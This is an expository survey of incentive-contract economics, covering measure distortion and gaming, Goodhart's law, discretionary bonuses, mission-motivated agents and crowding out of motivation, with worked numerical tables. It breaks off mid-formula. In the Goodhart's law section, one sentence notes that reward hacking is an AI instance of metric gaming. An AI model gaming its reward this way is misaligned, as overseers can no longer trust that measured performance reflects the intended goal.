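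In an example from Baker, a firm wants valuable inventions and pays its researcher for each patent. The researcher can tell which ideas will make money and which will easily get through the patent office, and he uses that knowledge to choose the ones that will get through. Economists call this gaming. It needn't involve fraud, since every patent may be genuine.

Lowering the bonus b reduces the loss from gaming, but at any positive b the agent in the example still puts twice as much effort into the wrong state as into the right one. The firm pays for this waste even when b is low, because the participation constraint requires his expected pay to compensate him for all his effort, useful or not.

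### Distortion as an angle

The same arithmetic works for a job with two tasks and no hidden state. Suppose each unit of e1 adds f1 to value and g1 to the measure, and each unit of e2 adds f2 and g2. The cost of effort is e1²/2 + e2²/2, so the tasks do not compete for the agent's energy. He chooses e1 = bg1 and e2 = bg2, and Gibbons derives the best bonus rate for an agent who does not mind risk:

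b = (f1g1 + f2g2) / (g1² + g2²) = (|f| / |g|) cos θ

Here f and g are arrows on a plane, with task 1 along one axis and task 2 along the other. Their lengths are |f| and |g|, and θ is the angle between them. The principal wants the agent's effort to go in the direction of f, but it will go in the direction of g if she bases pay on the measure.

The ratio |f|/|g| only corrects for units. If the measure were doubled, the principal would halve b and nothing else would change. The angle θ determines how much of the first-best surplus the contract can achieve. Substituting the best b into the surplus gives |f|²cos²θ/2, which is the first-best surplus multiplied by cos²θ. The contract achieves 97% of the first-best surplus at 10 degrees, 25% at 60 degrees, and none at 90 degrees.

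Treating Baker's numbers as two tasks gives f = (10, 5) and g = (5, 10). The angle between these vectors is about 37 degrees, b is again 0.8, and the surplus is 40 out of a possible 62.5, or 64%.

Feltham and Xie had analysed this mismatch, which they called incongruity, in *Performance Measure Congruity and Diversity in Multi-Task Principal/Agent Relations* (1994). They also studied how a principal can combine measures. Suppose she can measure task 1 separately and without error. If she pays 0.5 on the original measure and 7.5 per unit of task 1, the agent chooses efforts of 10 and 5, which are the first-best levels. The extra measure covers only one of the two tasks, but adding it corrects how the agent divides effort between them.

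*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker 2002) describes any performance measure by two properties, distortion and risk, and treats many questions about incentive pay as trade-offs between them. *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen 2006) uses the angle and gives the formula for a risk-averse agent, which adds rs² to the denominator. Suppose the principal can choose between the measure above, which is free of noise, and a noisy one that is perfectly aligned with her objective. The aligned measure is better if its rs² is below about 70. Above that, the noise-free measure is better, even though it is slightly distorted.

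The angle is a complete guide only when the agent's costs are this simple. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* generalises the index to cases where one task affects the cost of another. In the earlier multitask example, two tasks are equally valuable but only one earns a bonus. If there is no risk, the best bonus achieves half of the possible gain over a flat wage when the tasks are unrelated, three quarters when they are complements (k = −0.5) and a quarter when they are substitutes (k = 0.5), although f and g are the same in all three cases.

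### Good predictors that make bad targets

A performance measure that has closely tracked value in the past can still misdirect effort when a firm ties bonuses to it. Gibbons, drawing on Baker's later work, calls choosing a measure for its past correlation with value a persistent confusion. A division's accounting earnings and the company's share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle moves both. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, while the share price also reflects long-run ones. A manager whose bonus depends on earnings will therefore neglect the long run.

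In an extreme case, value depends on effort on one task, e1, and the measure depends on effort on another, e2. A common shock with a variance of 9 affects both value and the measure, and each also has its own noise with a variance of 1. While pay is flat and effort does not vary, the correlation between value and the measure is 0.9, all of it due to the common shock. A bonus on the measure can change only effort, not the shock, and it makes the agent work on e2 alone, which adds nothing to value.

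Kaarbøe and Olsen report that Baker used school tests to explain why informative measures degrade. A school may learn a good deal from standardised tests as long as it doesn't use the scores to motivate teachers. Once it pays teachers for high scores, they have a reason to teach to the test, which raises scores without improving what the school cares about.

Performance measures that misdirect effort are an instance of Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated about monetary policy. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote his original version, that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once somebody relies on it to control events. They apply the idea to any system that people use a metric to improve, and distinguish several ways in which pushing too hard on the metric becomes useless or harmful. In AI, one such failure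 is called reward hacking.

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explained that the law concerns not coincidences but real regularities that depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. In the school, that institution is the teachers' pay. More years of data from before the bonus would only make the school more confident in a relationship that the bonus is about to change.

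However, a measure may still misdirect effort when it is left out of the pay formula. Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that good scores can make a teacher look talented, and so lead to a higher salary later or a better class. They analyse an agent who works for two periods and whose early results affect what others think of his ability. In some versions of their model, a principal does best to promote people strictly on verifiable results, even when she has better evidence of who is more able. She will sometimes promote the wrong person, but her staff lose the incentive to work on things that merely make them look talented.

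### Wasted effort and displaced effort

Baker's model and Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model both explain why bonuses are often weak, and people tend to cite them together, but the harm arises differently in each. In the multitask model, the bonus draws effort away from unpaid work that competes with the paid task. In Baker's model, harm can arise even if the agent has only one kind of effort to give. Because he knows something the principal doesn't, the bonus leads him to work hard at the wrong times and too little when it matters.

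The two problems call for different remedies. If tasks compete for an agent's effort, the principal can divide them between two people or ban the activity that draws effort away. Neither remedy helps when a researcher picks the wrong ideas, because choosing among ideas is his job. The principal could instead find a measure that tracks the value of his work across the situations he is likely to face. An employer who confuses the two problems might split a job between two people, both of whom still game the measure.

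Neither explanation requires the agent to dislike risk. With r = 0, the best bonus in the multitask formula is still only 0.5 when k = 0.5, and b is 0.8 in Baker's example, which makes no allowance for risk. In the one-task model, a risk-neutral agent could solve the problem by paying the principal a fixed fee and keeping the value of what he produces. That would work here too if the agent could own the value he creates, but a mechanic at Sears cannot own the company's reputation.

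### Judgement as a second bonus

A supervisor who knows the work can often tell whether a repair was needed, even if no formula can measure this. In a typical year, half of a worker's pay at Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, came from a bonus based on his supervisor's opinion of qualities such as dependability and cooperation. Courts cannot enforce a promise to pay for work that the supervisor considers good, so the worker has to trust the firm. Economists call this a relational contract, an informal agreement that the parties keep only because they value the continuing relationship.

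Baker and colleagues model a firm that can use both kinds of bonus. In each period the worker either succeeds, which is worth 1 to the firm, or fails, and his effort e is the probability of success. Both sides see the result but cannot prove it in court. The objective measure is 1 with probability μe and 0 otherwise. The worker learns μ before he acts. It averages 1, but in some periods hard work barely raises the chance of a 1, and in others a little work raises it a lot. The variance of μ, written v here, is the measure's distortion.

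The firm pays b when the objective measure equals 1 and promises a discretionary bonus, d, when the worker succeeds. If it used only the contractual bonus, Baker's formula would give b = 1/(1 + v). A discretionary bonus of d = 1 would induce first-best effort if the worker believed the firm would pay it.

After a success, the firm can save d by refusing to pay. The worker will then never trust it again, though he will still accept a written contract. If the firm's discount rate is i, it keeps its promise only if d is no greater than the profit it would lose in each later period, divided by i. With a cost of effort of ce²/2, that loss is

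(2d − d²)/(2c) × v/(1 + v)

Setting this equal to id and dividing by d gives the largest promise the worker can believe:

d = 2 − 2ci(1 + v)/v

If the formula gives a number below 0, d is 0, and if it gives a number above 1, d is 1. Given d, the contractual bonus addresses the shortfall left by the promise, so b = (1 − d)/(1 + v).

As v falls, d also falls. A firm with a good objective measure can manage well enough without its workers' trust, so it has little to lose by breaking a promise, and its workers know it. The table uses illustrative values from Baker and colleagues: c = 6, a discount rate of 8%, and an outside job worth 0.02 to the worker.

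| Distortion, v | Contractual bonus, b | Discretionary bonus, d | Firm's expected profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.063 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.058 |

Improving the measure from v = 2 to v = 0.5 cuts the firm's profit by about a third, because the firm can no longer sustain its promise of a discretionary bonus, which worked better than the new measure does. With no objective measure, the firm could sustain a discretionary bonus of 0.69 and earn 0.056, more than it earns at v = 0.5. The written contract makes up for the lost trust only when the measure is nearly perfect.

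The effect reverses when the objective measure is too poor to support a profitable contract by itself, which in this example means v above about 3.2. A firm that broke its promise to pay a discretionary bonus would then have to close. A better measure increases what the firm would lose by closing, so its workers can believe a larger promise. At a discount rate of 9% and v = 4, neither type of bonus is workable alone, but a discretionary bonus of 0.56 combined with a contractual bonus of 0.09 is.

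Baker and colleagues think this is how Lincoln Electric sustained such large discretionary bonuses. The firm also paid piece rates, which helped make its workers more than twice as productive as the industry average, so it had a great deal to lose if they stopped trusting it. By contrast, they cite IBM in the early 1990s, whose declining prospects made its promise of lifetime employment harder to believe. Both cases fit the model, but Baker and colleagues chose them, and other explanations would fit them too.

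The calculation assumes that the supervisor judges perfectly. Baker and colleagues also considered supervisors who are biased or see only part of the work, and the main results still held. As the supervisor's judgement gets worse, the firm relies less on discretion and more on the contract.

A supervisor can also use judgement to correct the objective measure itself. If she learns afterwards how easy the measure was to move (μ), she could pay 1/μ for a good result, which is 2 when μ is 0.5 and 0.5 when μ is 2. This removes any reason for gaming. The firm will be most tempted to break its promise when it owes the largest payments. It can reduce that temptation by guaranteeing 0.5 in the contract and leaving only the rest to discretion. If the temptation is still too strong, the firm does best to guarantee somewhat more, even though the worker will then try too hard on days when the measure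 is easy to move.

### Hiring to offset the measure

A principal who cannot improve the measure or make believable promises can still choose whom to hire. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) extends Baker's model to a manager who divides a fixed budget between two aims, such as profit and the environment. She knows more than the board about what the money will do. The board can measure profit much better than environmental results, so it sets a higher bonus for profit, b1, than for the environment, b2.

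The manager has her own preferred division of the budget, and moving away from it reduces her utility by c/2 times the square of the distance. The bonuses, b1 for profit and b2 for the environmental measure, shift her choice towards profit by (b1 − b2)/c on average. With b1 = 0.3, b2 = 0.1 and c = 1, the shift is 20 percentage points. Raising b2 would correct the balance, but it would also encourage her to game the environmental measure.

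If the board wants an even split, it can hire a manager who would naturally give profit only 30%. It can then make the bonuses even more unequal, using a strong incentive where measurement is good and relying on her convictions where it is poor. She will want a higher salary because the bonuses regularly lead her to choose budgets she dislikes. Chaigneau and Sahuguet find that a manager who shares the board's preferences exactly is the better choice if she knows no more than the board, or if the measures are worthless or perfect.

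Companies that profess environmental aims often pay their executives very little for meeting them, and critics have called this window dressing. According to Chaigneau and Sahuguet, it could equally be good contract design by a board that has hired a committed environmentalist. The bonus scheme looks the same in both cases, so to tell them apart an outsider would have to find out whether the executive is committed to those aims.

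## Agents who care about the result

An executive committed to the environment will do some environmental work without a bonus, and if she were committed enough, the board would not need to offer one. Holmstrom and Milgrom noted this extreme case in 1991. If the agent's private cost of effort, C, is the negative of the principal's benefit, B, the two have the same objective, and a bonus rate of zero achieves the first-best. The quality of the performance measure doesn't matter, because the agent's pay doesn't depend on it.

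An agent can care about the result as much as the principal does and still do less work than the principal wants. A doctor may want his patients to recover just as much as the hospital does, but only he loses sleep working the night shifts. He will stop when his satisfaction no longer makes up for his tiredness, even if the hospital would gain from his continuing. The hospital then has to decide what bonus, if any, to offer him.

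### How large a bonus a motivated agent needs

Besley and Ghatak (2005) answered this question in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, with schools, charities and public agencies in mind. In their model, a project succeeds or fails. The agent's effort, e, is the probability of success and reduces his payoff by e²/2. Success is worth p to the principal and, apart from any pay, m to the agent, so m measures his mission motivation. The principal knows m, and both are risk-neutral.

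The first-best outcome is unattainable here because the agent has no savings. His pay therefore cannot fall below some floor, w, even when the project fails, and the principal can neither fine him for failure nor sell him the job. The best she can do is pay him w whatever happens and add a bonus, b, if the project succeeds.

The agent's payoff is w + e(b + m) − e²/2, so he chooses e = b + m. The principal expects to keep (p − b)(b + m) − w. If she raises b slightly, she gains p − b from the extra chance of success, but she also pays more for every success she would have had anyway, and those come with probability b + m. She stops where the two are equal, at

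b = (p − m)/2

or at zero if m is greater than p. A motivated agent often succeeds without a bonus, so much of any bonus she offers him buys nothing.

This formula applies when the agent has poor alternatives. If he could get a payoff of u elsewhere, his payoff here, which works out at (b + m)²/2 + w, must be at least u. When u is high enough for this to matter, the bonus has to be

b = √(2(u − w)) − m

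The table takes p = 0.4 and a pay floor of zero.

| Motivation, m | b, weak outside option | Effort | b, outside option worth 0.08 | Effort | First-best effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

With a weak outside option, the agent with m = 0.2 works 50% harder than the unmotivated one for half the bonus. His effort rises by only 0.1 because the principal takes part of the benefit of his motivation by paying him less. The agent with m = 0.5 cares about success more than the principal does, but his effort is still well below the first-best because he ignores what success is worth to her. A bonus would make him work harder, but it would cost her more than it brought in.

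With the better outside option, the first two agents both supply effort of 0.4. The outside option determines their effort, and their motivation affects only how much the principal has to pay them. The third agent gets 0.125 from the work itself, so he prefers it to an outside offer of 0.08.

Mission-driven employers should therefore use more incentive pay when private firms are thriving and hiring. Besley and Ghatak use this idea to interpret changes in British public services. In their account, Margaret Thatcher's governments lowered motivation in the 1980s by trying to change the services' mission, but with unemployment high, incentives changed little. In the 1990s, jobs became plentiful and private wages rose, and public employers began to consider incentive schemes like those in private firms. This is an after-the-fact explanation of one country's history, and other things also changed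 in those years.

The weak-option columns also show how easily comparisons between organisations can mislead. The largest bonus goes with the least effort and the smallest with the most, so somebody comparing the three might conclude that bonuses discourage work. In the model, a larger bonus would make every one of these agents work harder. The pattern arises because employers with motivated staff need smaller bonuses. (Besley and Ghatak take m as fixed, and if pay also alters motivation the comparison is harder still to interpret.)

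Besley and Ghatak cite studies of American hospitals, in which for-profit hospitals relied more on performance bonuses for their managers than nonprofit hospitals. Where managed care had made the market more competitive, nonprofit hospitals tied their top managers' pay more closely to economic performance. Both findings fit their model. The multitask model would also explain the first finding if nonprofit hospitals cared more about hard-to-measure quality, and Besley and Ghatak present their theory as adding to that explanation.

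Weak incentives are not always best for motivated agents, however. *Power of Incentives with Motivated Agents in Public Organizations* studies an altruistic agent who serves different types of customer that a public regulator cannot tell apart. The best arrangement includes a high-powered contract for some customers and never includes one that simply reimburses the agent's costs.

### Matching people to missions

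So far m has depended only on the agent, but it may also depend on the principal's mission. A teacher devoted to religious education, for example, may care little about the success of a secular school. Besley and Ghatak assume two kinds of mission and two kinds of motivated agent, each of whom values success more when the principal shares his mission.

Suppose schools lie on a scale from 0, wholly secular, to 1, strongly religious. A head teacher's ideal school is at 0, and a teacher's is at 0.6. Success at their own ideal school is worth 0.4 to the head teacher and 0.3 to the teacher. For each of them, that value falls by half the square of the distance between their ideal and the actual school. Both have weak outside options, and the pay floor is again zero.

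| School | p | m | Bonus | Effort | Head's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her ideal, with this teacher | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.068 |
| Halfway between their ideals | 0.355 | 0.255 | 0.05 | 0.305 | 0.093 |
| Her ideal, with a like-minded teacher | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.123 |

The principal's payoff is (p + m)²/4, so she gains as much from an increase in the teacher's enthusiasm as from an equal increase in her own. If she can commit to a curriculum before hiring, the best choice for this pair is therefore the midpoint between their preferred curricula. This compromise raises effort and cuts the bonus by almost two thirds, but she would do better still with a teacher who agreed with her from the start.

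Competition for staff can match principals with agents who share their views. If a secular school head employs a religious teacher and a religious head employs a secular one, each head and the teacher who shares her views could gain by leaving their current partners to work together. Besley and Ghatak show that an arrangement is stable, meaning that no such pair wants to break away, only if every principal has an agent who shares her views.

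Besley and Ghatak apply the result to school policy. A government that imposes the halfway curriculum on every school leaves them all in the second row of the table, even if like-minded people work together. Letting schools choose their own missions moves them all to the third row, and effort rises by about 15% with no increase in the bonus. Besley and Ghatak concede that this view of competition may be too optimistic, since some missions have no social value and separating schools by ideology could divide society. And if some teachers are more motivated than others wherever they work, the most motivated teachers will end up with the most motivated heads, leaving other schools with neither.

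A head who cannot commit to a mission will choose the one she prefers once the teacher has signed. Staff may therefore want some assurance that the mission will last, such as a board of trustees or nonprofit status. Francois argues in *Not-for-profit Provision of Public Services* that concern for a service motivates extra effort only if workers believe the effort affects how much of the service people finally receive. If a nurse stays an extra hour and the owner of the care home responds by cutting an hour of paid care, the residents gain nothing and the owner keeps the saving. A nurse who expects this will go home on time, however much she cares about the residents. In *'Public service motivation' as an argument for government provision*, Francois (2000) set out conditions under which a government bureaucracy is better at obtaining effort from such workers.

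### When the mission has to change

An organisation whose staff believe in its mission will find it expensive to change that mission. Suppose a reform raises the value of success to the head in the third row from 0.4 to 0.5, but her teacher dislikes it and his m falls from 0.3 to 0.1. She would have to raise his bonus from 0.05 to 0.2, and he would still work less than before. Her payoff would fall from 0.123 to 0.09, so she rejects the reform even though it makes each success worth 25% more to her. If the teacher cared only about money, the reform would raise her payoff from 0.04 to 0.063.

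The teacher can't veto the reform, but the head of his school rejects it in her own interest because she depends on effort that she isn't paying for. Besley and Ghatak think this is one reason public bureaucracies have a reputation for resisting innovation, especially when reformers judge a change by its financial return alone. They made the same argument less formally in *Incentives, Choice, and Accountability in the Provision of Public Services* (2003), where they expected private firms without staff like the teacher to adapt more easily.

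The loss need not be permanent. If the head eventually replaces her teacher with one who likes the reformed school as much as his predecessor liked the old one, her payoff rises to 0.16. She loses slightly less in each period of the transition than she gains in each period after it, so the reform is worthwhile if the new arrangement lasts at least as long as the transition. A government that expects to lose the next election may not have that long. Besley and Ghatak suggest that this partly justifies letting senior officials change with the party in power.

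The same difficulty arises with outside funding. If a donor makes a gift conditional on a change of mission, the charity may have more money but its staff may be less willing to work. When President George W. Bush announced federal support for faith-based programmes in 2001, some conservatives worried that government involvement would undermine the churches' independence.

### Motivation alongside a flawed measure

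In Besley and Ghatak's model, both sides can see whether the project succeeded and write a bonus for success into the contract. A motivated agent then mainly saves the principal money. He is worth more to her when the measure of success is flawed, because he can choose to do work that isn't measured.

As an illustration, take a job with two tasks in which value is e1 + e2 and the measure captures only e1, without noise. The cost of effort is (e1² + e2²)/2, so the tasks don't compete. The agent doesn't mind risk, and he puts weight m, between 0 and 1, on the value he produces. His payoff is

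w + be1 + m(e1 + e2) − (e1² + e2²)/2

and he chooses e1 = b + m and e2 = m. The bonus has no effect on e2.

The surplus here counts value once and leaves out the agent's own satisfaction, so it is e1 + e2 − (e1² + e2²)/2. It is largest with respect to e1 when e1 = 1, which gives

b = 1 − m

Effort is then 1 on the first task and m on the second, for a surplus of 0.5 + m − m²/2.

| m | Best bonus | e1 | e2 | Surplus with the bonus | Surplus with no bonus |
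|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first-best surplus is 1, and an agent who cares only about money can produce at most half of it. Gibbons's formula gives the same answer, since the angle between the measure and value is 45 degrees. Doubling the bonus wouldn't help, because the agent would only overwork on the first task. Motivation leads an agent to work on the second task, which no bonus on this measure can do. An agent with m = 0.5 produces more surplus on a flat wage than the unmotivated agent does with the best bonus.

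A moderately motivated agent should still get a bonus. At m = 0.2 the bonus nearly doubles the surplus, and at m = 0.5 it raises the surplus by a sixth. The bonus does no harm here because the two tasks don't compete. If they did, with k = 0.5 as defined in the earlier multitask example, the best bonus for the agent with m = 0.5 would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, because the agent would do some of the extra work on the first task by working less on the second.

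The rule b = 1 − m also depends on leaving the agent's enjoyment of the result out of the surplus. If his enjoyment were included, each unit of effort would be worth 1 + m, and the best bonus would be 1 whatever his motivation. A principal who can lower the agent's salary by the full value of his enjoyment would include it, because she would then collect that value as well as the value of his work.

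### Devotion to a different version of the goal

In the illustration, the agent puts some weight on exactly what the principal values, but people drawn to a cause often have their own idea of it. A social worker may care more about the families she sees than the rules for spending public money, and a police officer may care more about convictions than suspects' rights. Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, argued that public agencies should want biased staff, and that the right bias differs between agencies.

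In the 2004 draft of the paper, an official decides whether a client should get a benefit or treatment. The principal wants correct decisions, and the official is more likely to decide a case correctly if she puts more effort into it. Officials differ in how much they care about clients, and some are hostile to them. A sympathetic official works harder than others only if clients gain, on average, from accurate decisions.

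Heart patients want the right decision about their treatment, since nobody wants an operation they don't need, so a hospital should hire the most caring staff it can find. Tax cheats, however, lose more from an accurate inspector than honest taxpayers gain, so an inspector who sympathised with taxpayers in general would have a reason to be less thorough.

Because of complaints, careful investigation can hurt suspects on average even when the guilty and the innocent have the same amount at stake. Suppose a traffic fine is 100 and half of the drivers an officer investigates are guilty. Drivers fined by mistake complain, and the authorities correct half of those mistakes. They catch only one in ten of the mistakes that let guilty drivers off, because those drivers keep quiet. Preventing a mistake therefore saves an innocent driver 50 on average but costs a guilty one 90. An officer who is fond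 of drivers has a reason to be careless, while one who dislikes them has a reason to get the facts right.

Doctors who order tests are an intermediate case. Patients like to have tests to be safe, but they value tests more when they are ill, and few can tell when a doctor has made a mistake. Prendergast concludes that caring doctors are probably still best. He is less confident about caring officials in benefit and immigration offices, where undeserving applicants have a lot to gain.

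Prendergast's evidence on attitudes fits his theory. In a 1964 survey, 83% of social workers considered service to clients important, while 9% mentioned obligations to taxpayers or the general public. Ethnographers have described police officers as suspicious and isolated from the public. But he acknowledges that the job might produce these attitudes, in which case they would not be evidence about whom agencies choose to hire.

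A more serious limitation is that bias in this model affects only how hard an official works. The principal can require her to report whatever she has found. If a hostile officer could invent evidence, or a sympathetic one could hide it, she would use her extra effort for her own ends, and the argument for hiring her would fail. The principal therefore has to monitor biased staff, but monitoring can discourage work. In *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, Prendergast presented evidence that Los Angeles police officers responded to closer oversight by doing less crime-fighting, apparently to avoid investigation.

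### Who benefits from the agent's devotion

Motivated agents in Besley and Ghatak's model tend to earn less. With weak outside options and p = 0.4, expected bonus pay is 0.04 for an agent with no motivation (m = 0), 0.03 for one with m = 0.2, and nothing for one with m = 0.5, who works hardest. In *Making a Difference*, Francois (2013) says that employees who accept less than they could get elsewhere are donating their labour, much as volunteers do.

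Whether the principal is exploiting motivated agents depends partly on who benefits from their motivation. When outside options are weak, the motivated agents are better off than the unmotivated one despite the cut in pay, because they value what they achieve. With an outside option worth 0.08, the agent with m = 0.2 gets a total payoff of 0.08, the same as an agent who doesn't care about the result. The principal's payoff rises from zero to 0.08, so she gets the entire benefit of his motivation.

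An agent who cares about the result can gain by hiding that motivation. *Signaling and Screening of Workers' Motivation* (Delfgaauw and Dur, 2005) drops the assumption that employers can see how motivated an applicant is, and finds that a firm with more bargaining power can extract more of what a worker gains from enjoying the job. An earlier version of the paper showed that when the firm has enough power, applicants conceal their enthusiasm in interviews to get a better offer, and some workers may end up in the wrong firms as a result. Underpaying the most devoted staff can therefore make it harder for an employer to find more of them. Committing to a minimum wage may help, and may even benefit the employer, because applicants then have less to lose by being honest.

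### Whether low pay attracts the motivated

An employer who cannot see motivation might try to select for it by offering a low wage, which only people who value the job for other reasons would accept. Delfgaauw and Dur report an earlier model, by Handy and Katz (1998), in which a firm commits to low pay for this reason and can be certain that every applicant is motivated.

Delfgaauw and Dur object that the most motivated person may never see the job advertisement. Suppose there are three suitable people, with motivation worth 3, 2 and 1. Each could earn 10 elsewhere, would accept a wage of 10 minus his motivation, and would produce 10 plus his motivation. Each has a 50% chance of seeing the advertisement, and the employer picks at random among those who apply.

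| Wage | Who would apply | Chance of filling the job | Average output if filled | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | The most motivated | 0.5 | 13 | 3.00 |
| 8 | The top two | 0.75 | 12.5 | 3.38 |
| 9 | All three | 0.875 | 12 | 2.63 |

Raising the wage lowers the average motivation of applicants, as advocates of low pay expect, but the lowest wage leaves the post empty too often. The best wage in this example is 8. It would be 9 if an empty post cost the employer 10, as an unstaffed hospital ward easily might.

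Applying for a job also takes time and trouble. Someone who expects the employer to offer only the lowest wage he would accept won't apply, because the job wouldn't make up for that effort. Delfgaauw and Dur find that if applying takes any time or trouble at all, committing to a maximum wage is useless, while committing to a minimum wage helps attract motivated people.

Low pay fails in another way if applicants disagree about the goal. Besley and Ghatak's agent enjoys only the successes he contributes to. The officials in Prendergast's draft care what happens to clients no matter who handles the case, so they compare their own work with what someone else would do in the job. Prendergast gives the example of a pacifist in wartime, who would want to enlist under this assumption because he would shoot fewer people than the soldier he replaced. Under Besley and Ghatak's assumption, he would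 stay away from the army.

When people consider who would otherwise get the job, moderate pay can attract both the applicants the principal most wants and those she least wants. People who care deeply about clients apply because they will do the work better than whoever would replace them. People who don't care about clients, or wish them harm, apply because they can collect the wage and don't mind doing the work badly. Those in between stay away because they don't care enough to work harder than a replacement and would feel guilty about working less hard. Prendergast expects this split only where officials have real discretion and applicants hold strong and varied views. A welfare office may attract some people eager to help claimants and others eager to catch them out, but few people feel that strongly about issuing driving licences.

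A higher wage makes an official work harder to keep her job, but it also attracts more applicants, both good workers and poor ones. Average effort may rise or fall depending on which group supplies more of the newcomers. If the wage is high enough, everyone applies and the agency hires a random sample of the workforce. Cutting the wage tends to leave only applicants who feel strongly for or against the agency's purpose, and as it approaches zero, the only poor workers who still apply are those who want to thwart that purpose. Theory alone therefore cannot settle whether an employer should pay more, so researchers have turned to recruitment trials.

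## When pay changes motivation

In Besley and Ghatak's model, the agent's effort is the sum of the bonus, b, and his mission motivation, m, so a bonus can't make him work less. Many critics of incentive pay reject this assumption. The survey *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motives* treats public arguments about incentive pay as disputes over how to specify the principal-agent model. It finds that the basic model supports the advocates, while the critics' claims hold under behavioural assumptions that are more realistic but ad hoc.

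### From blood donation to crowding out

In 1970 Richard Titmuss, a British scholar of social policy, argued that paying blood donors could reduce the supply of blood. Bénabou and Tirole cite a 1973 finding by William Upton that payment brought in new donors but reduced donations from people who had regularly given for nothing. Whether total supply rises or falls then depends on which group's donations change more.

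Psychologists made a related claim, that paying people for a task can reduce their enjoyment of it. Edward Deci paid some students to work on a puzzle, and once the pay stopped they played with it less than students who had never been paid. In 1997 the Swiss economist Bruno Frey combined the two ideas in a theory of crowding out. According to Sliwka's *Trust as a Signal of a Social Norm and the Hidden Costs* (2007), Frey allowed the agent's dislike of effort to grow with the pay for it.

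Crowding out reduces effort only if the loss of motivation is larger than the bonus. Suppose success is worth 0.4 to the principal, the agent's intrinsic motivation m is 0.3, and any bonus cuts m by 0.2. Pay cannot fall below zero, and the agent has poor alternatives.

| Bonus | Effort if m stays at 0.3 | Profit | Effort if any bonus cuts m to 0.1 | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.1200 | 0.30 | 0.1200 |
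| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.1225 | 0.15 | 0.0525 |
| 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.1125 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.1000 | 0.30 | 0.0600 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.0600 | 0.40 | 0.0400 |

Without crowding out, the principal's best bonus is 0.05. With crowding out, the best positive bonus is 0.15, but she earns almost twice as much by offering none. A bonus must exceed 0.2 to raise effort above its no-bonus level, and a bonus that large gives the agent at least half the value of each success. If she wrongly assumes that pay adds to motivation without reducing it, she will offer 0.05 and halve the agent's effort compared with offering no bonus.

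The bonus raised profit by only 0.0025, so a fall in m of just 0.01 would be enough to make it a mistake. By contrast, an agent who starts with m = 0.1 could lose all his motivation, and the best bonus would still leave the principal no worse off than paying none. Crowding out is therefore a much bigger danger with devoted staff than with indifferent ones.

The example assumes that m falls but doesn't explain why. Predicting when pay will do harm requires an explanation, and economists have proposed several.

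### A bonus as bad news about the job

In Bénabou and Tirole's *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003), an agent works if his chance of success, multiplied by the sum of his own benefit from success and the bonus, is at least his cost of effort. If he knows as much as the principal does, the bonus adds to the motivation he already has. This may no longer hold when the principal knows more than he does about how unpleasant the task is or how good he is at it.

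Suppose an owner wants a repairman to strip down an old machine. The job is worth 10 to her and gives him satisfaction worth 4. The effort is as bad for him as losing 2 if the machine is clean and 6 if it is rusted, and the two conditions are equally likely. She knows the machine's condition, but he has only a colleague's opinion. The colleague speaks well of 90% of clean machines and 30% of rusted ones. If the repairman knew the condition, he would strip a clean machine without a bonus and a rusted one for a bonus of 2.

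When the machine is rusted, the owner has more reason to offer the bonus because she fears the worker has heard a bad report from his colleague. But she can't offer it only for rusted machines. If she did, the worker would take the lack of a bonus as proof that the machine was clean and accept the job whatever his colleague had said. She could then save money by not offering the bonus even when the machine was rusted.

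In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy, she offers nothing for a clean machine and a bonus of 2 for six out of seven rusted ones. He always accepts the bonus. When she offers nothing, he accepts after every good report and after five out of seven bad ones. For a rusted machine, the bonus raises the chance that he does the job from 80% to 100%. But because she offers it only for rusted machines, he also learns that the machine is rusted. Before any report or offer, he expected the job to cost him 4. The bonus raises his estimate to 6, while an offer of nothing lowers it to 2.5. After receiving a bonus, he will refuse if she later asks him to strip a similar machine unpaid.

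Bénabou and Tirole prove more generally that, among the bonuses principals choose in equilibrium, a larger one makes the agent more likely to work now but lowers his opinion of the task afterwards. This lower opinion can spread to related work, as when a child paid to do maths homework concludes that physics is dull too. It also makes rewards hard to withdraw, which may be why parents hesitate to start paying for homework even when the sums are small.

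The explanation requires the principal to have relevant information that the agent lacks, and to be more tempted to offer a bonus when that information is bad. Bénabou and Tirole think the first condition is more common in schools than in standardised jobs, where everyone knows what the work is like. The second condition can also fail. A manager who moves from a fixed salary to running a new division on performance pay will probably take the bonus scheme as a sign of confidence. A reward not promised in advance can also encourage a worker, because he learns from it that his boss thought well of his work.

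### Pay and the meaning of a good deed

Blood donors don't suppose that the blood bank knows something about donating that they don't. Bénabou and Tirole concede that their 2003 model doesn't apply to such activities, and their 2006 model gives a different reason for crowding out. In the notation used here, a person who puts effort e into a good deed receives

ae + gbe − C(e) + A·E(a | e, b) − G·E(g | e, b)

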